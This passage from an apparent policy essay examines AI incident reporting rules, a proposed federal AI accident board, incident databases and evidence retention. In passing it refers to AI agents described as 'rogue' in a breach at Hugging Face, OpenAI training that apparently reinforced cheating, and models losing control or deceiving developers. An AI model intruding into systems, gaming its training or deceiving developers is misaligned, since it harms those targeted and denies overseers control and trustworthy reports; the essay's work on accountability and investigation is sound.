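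The triggers leave gaps. California's rule covers loss of control of a model only if somebody dies or is injured, and nobody was at Hugging Face. Its clause on models that deceive their developers doesn't require an injury, but it excludes tests designed to elicit deception and requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so a company could argue that it doesn't apply. The federal FRONTIER Act, a bill, would cover loss of control without any injury, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. None of the American rules would cover the hospital's booking agent.

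The EU's rule has a different weakness, which is that the provider's deadline starts when it establishes a causal link between its AI system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A vendor that sincerely believed the technician had caused the cancellations might conclude that it had nothing to report. The law's duties also take effect in stages, and Article 73 covers systems classed as high-risk, which might not include a booking agent.

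The EU code's reporting requirements come closest to what investigators need, although "root cause" is a poor term for events that usually have several causes. Ezell et al. noted in 2025, when the code was still a draft, that the EU had not explained how companies should do the analysis. A report due within days can also give only a first explanation. Hugging Face's first guess about its intruder was wrong, and a regulator that never followed up on such a guess would keep the mistake on record. Reporting rules would work better if they required a factual account first and a revisable explanation some months later.

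### A federal accident board for AI

In the Guardian in September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, proposed a federal investigator. Common Dreams' *‘Urgency Is Real’* quotes their complaint that no agency has "both the mandate and expertise" to investigate OpenAI's conduct and the breach at Hugging Face. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the breach had OpenAI's consent.

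The proposed body would be modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board. It could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and hire outside experts such as METR. To protect companies, it could open an investigation only after clearly defined events and would have to limit its inquiry to the incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that companies did not face several investigations at once.

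The powers to compel evidence would fix the most obvious problem with the outside review of the breach, which was that reviewers could not examine the main model or its training. The limits need more thought, because if "the incident" meant the days of the intrusion, the board would miss the warnings in May and the training that came before them. Giving one agency priority would save companies trouble, but several disasters that investigators studied more than once, Chernobyl above all, show how much a second inquiry can correct. Congress could keep some of that benefit by letting other agencies and the company attach their disagreements to the final report. It could also copy the Safety Board's powers without copying its duty to find a probable cause.

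A board would investigate only a few serious cases, and a single case seldom shows which factors matter most often. Several groups therefore want a national database as well. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit, argued in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that companies could investigate root causes better if they could see several incidents together. If 20 hospitals with different vendors all had booking failures involving blank fields, it would be much harder to blame one technician.

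### Can a no-blame inquiry protect the company?

Critics worry that an inquiry into how an AI system behaved will excuse the people who ran it. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that investigators of the Hugging Face breach risk "building the company's defense for it" if they begin with the model's behaviour. They want investigators to begin with managers' decisions and treat the breach as an ordinary failure of safeguards. They think calling the agents "rogue" makes a predictable result look like a surprise.

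This is a good objection to inquiries that stop at the model, and Ezell's three categories are vulnerable to it. It is weaker against the Australian approach, which requires investigators to look at risk controls and organisations as well as individual actions. Nguyen and her co-authors also come close to replacing one dominant cause with another by describing outputs as simply the result of human decisions. People chose the training, but OpenAI's staff apparently did not know it had reinforced cheating, and preventing a repeat requires finding out how that happened.

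A no-blame inquiry can still shield a company if nobody else investigates. For AI, bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would have to conduct the separate proceedings assumed in Annex 13. Both are already investigating OpenAI.

### Reports that nobody publishes

Aviation's rules work less well in practice than on paper. Mark Searle of the airline association IATA told Reuters in November 2026 that countries publish final reports on only about half of the accidents they investigate under Annex 13. Centre for Aviation's *ICAO updates accident investigation framework to address conflicts of interest* gives IATA's figure as 48% for accidents since 2018. China has still not published a final report on the 2022 China Eastern crash.

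Hassan Shahidi, who runs the Flight Safety Foundation, said investigating bodies usually blame a shortage of experts, and some cases are sensitive because someone may have crashed the plane on purpose. The law firm DAC Beachcroft adds that a government may be slow to investigate when its own agencies are implicated. Investigations of AI harm would face all of these problems, since few governments have enough specialists and a military may be both investigator and suspect, as in Minab.

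In March 2026 ICAO amended Annex 13 to keep conflicts of interest from stopping or compromising investigations (ICAO, 2026). The Bangladesh Monitor's *ICAO updates global standards for aircraft accident investigations* reports that countries will be able to hand an investigation to another country or invite observers, and that investigators must have immediate and unrestricted access to all the evidence. The changes apply only from November 2028, and handing over an investigation will be voluntary. An AI board would do better with a publication date fixed by law and a duty to explain publicly any missed deadline.

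### Companies hold the evidence

Investigators can collect the wreckage of a crashed plane, but the evidence from an AI incident is mostly files on a company's computers. Nguyen and her co-authors count four main public sources on the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI wrote one, its researchers gave another as a conference talk, and a third relied on access that OpenAI granted. Only Hugging Face's own account was independent of OpenAI. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) had already contrasted how much the two companies were disclosing.

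The power to subpoena records helps only if the records still exist. In 2025 Anthropic kept most users' conversations for 30 days by default, and some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. Privacy is a good reason for such limits, but an investigator who asks for the logs two months after an accident may find that the company deleted them under its normal policy. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, which would usually give somebody time to notice the harm and ask for them.

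Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records after an accident. An equivalent rule for AI would require companies to keep the logs, the settings and the exact model version once they learned of a serious harm that their system might have contributed to. The rule would have to apply before anyone had decided whether AI was a cause, because otherwise a company that concluded its system was not responsible could delete evidence that might prove it wrong.
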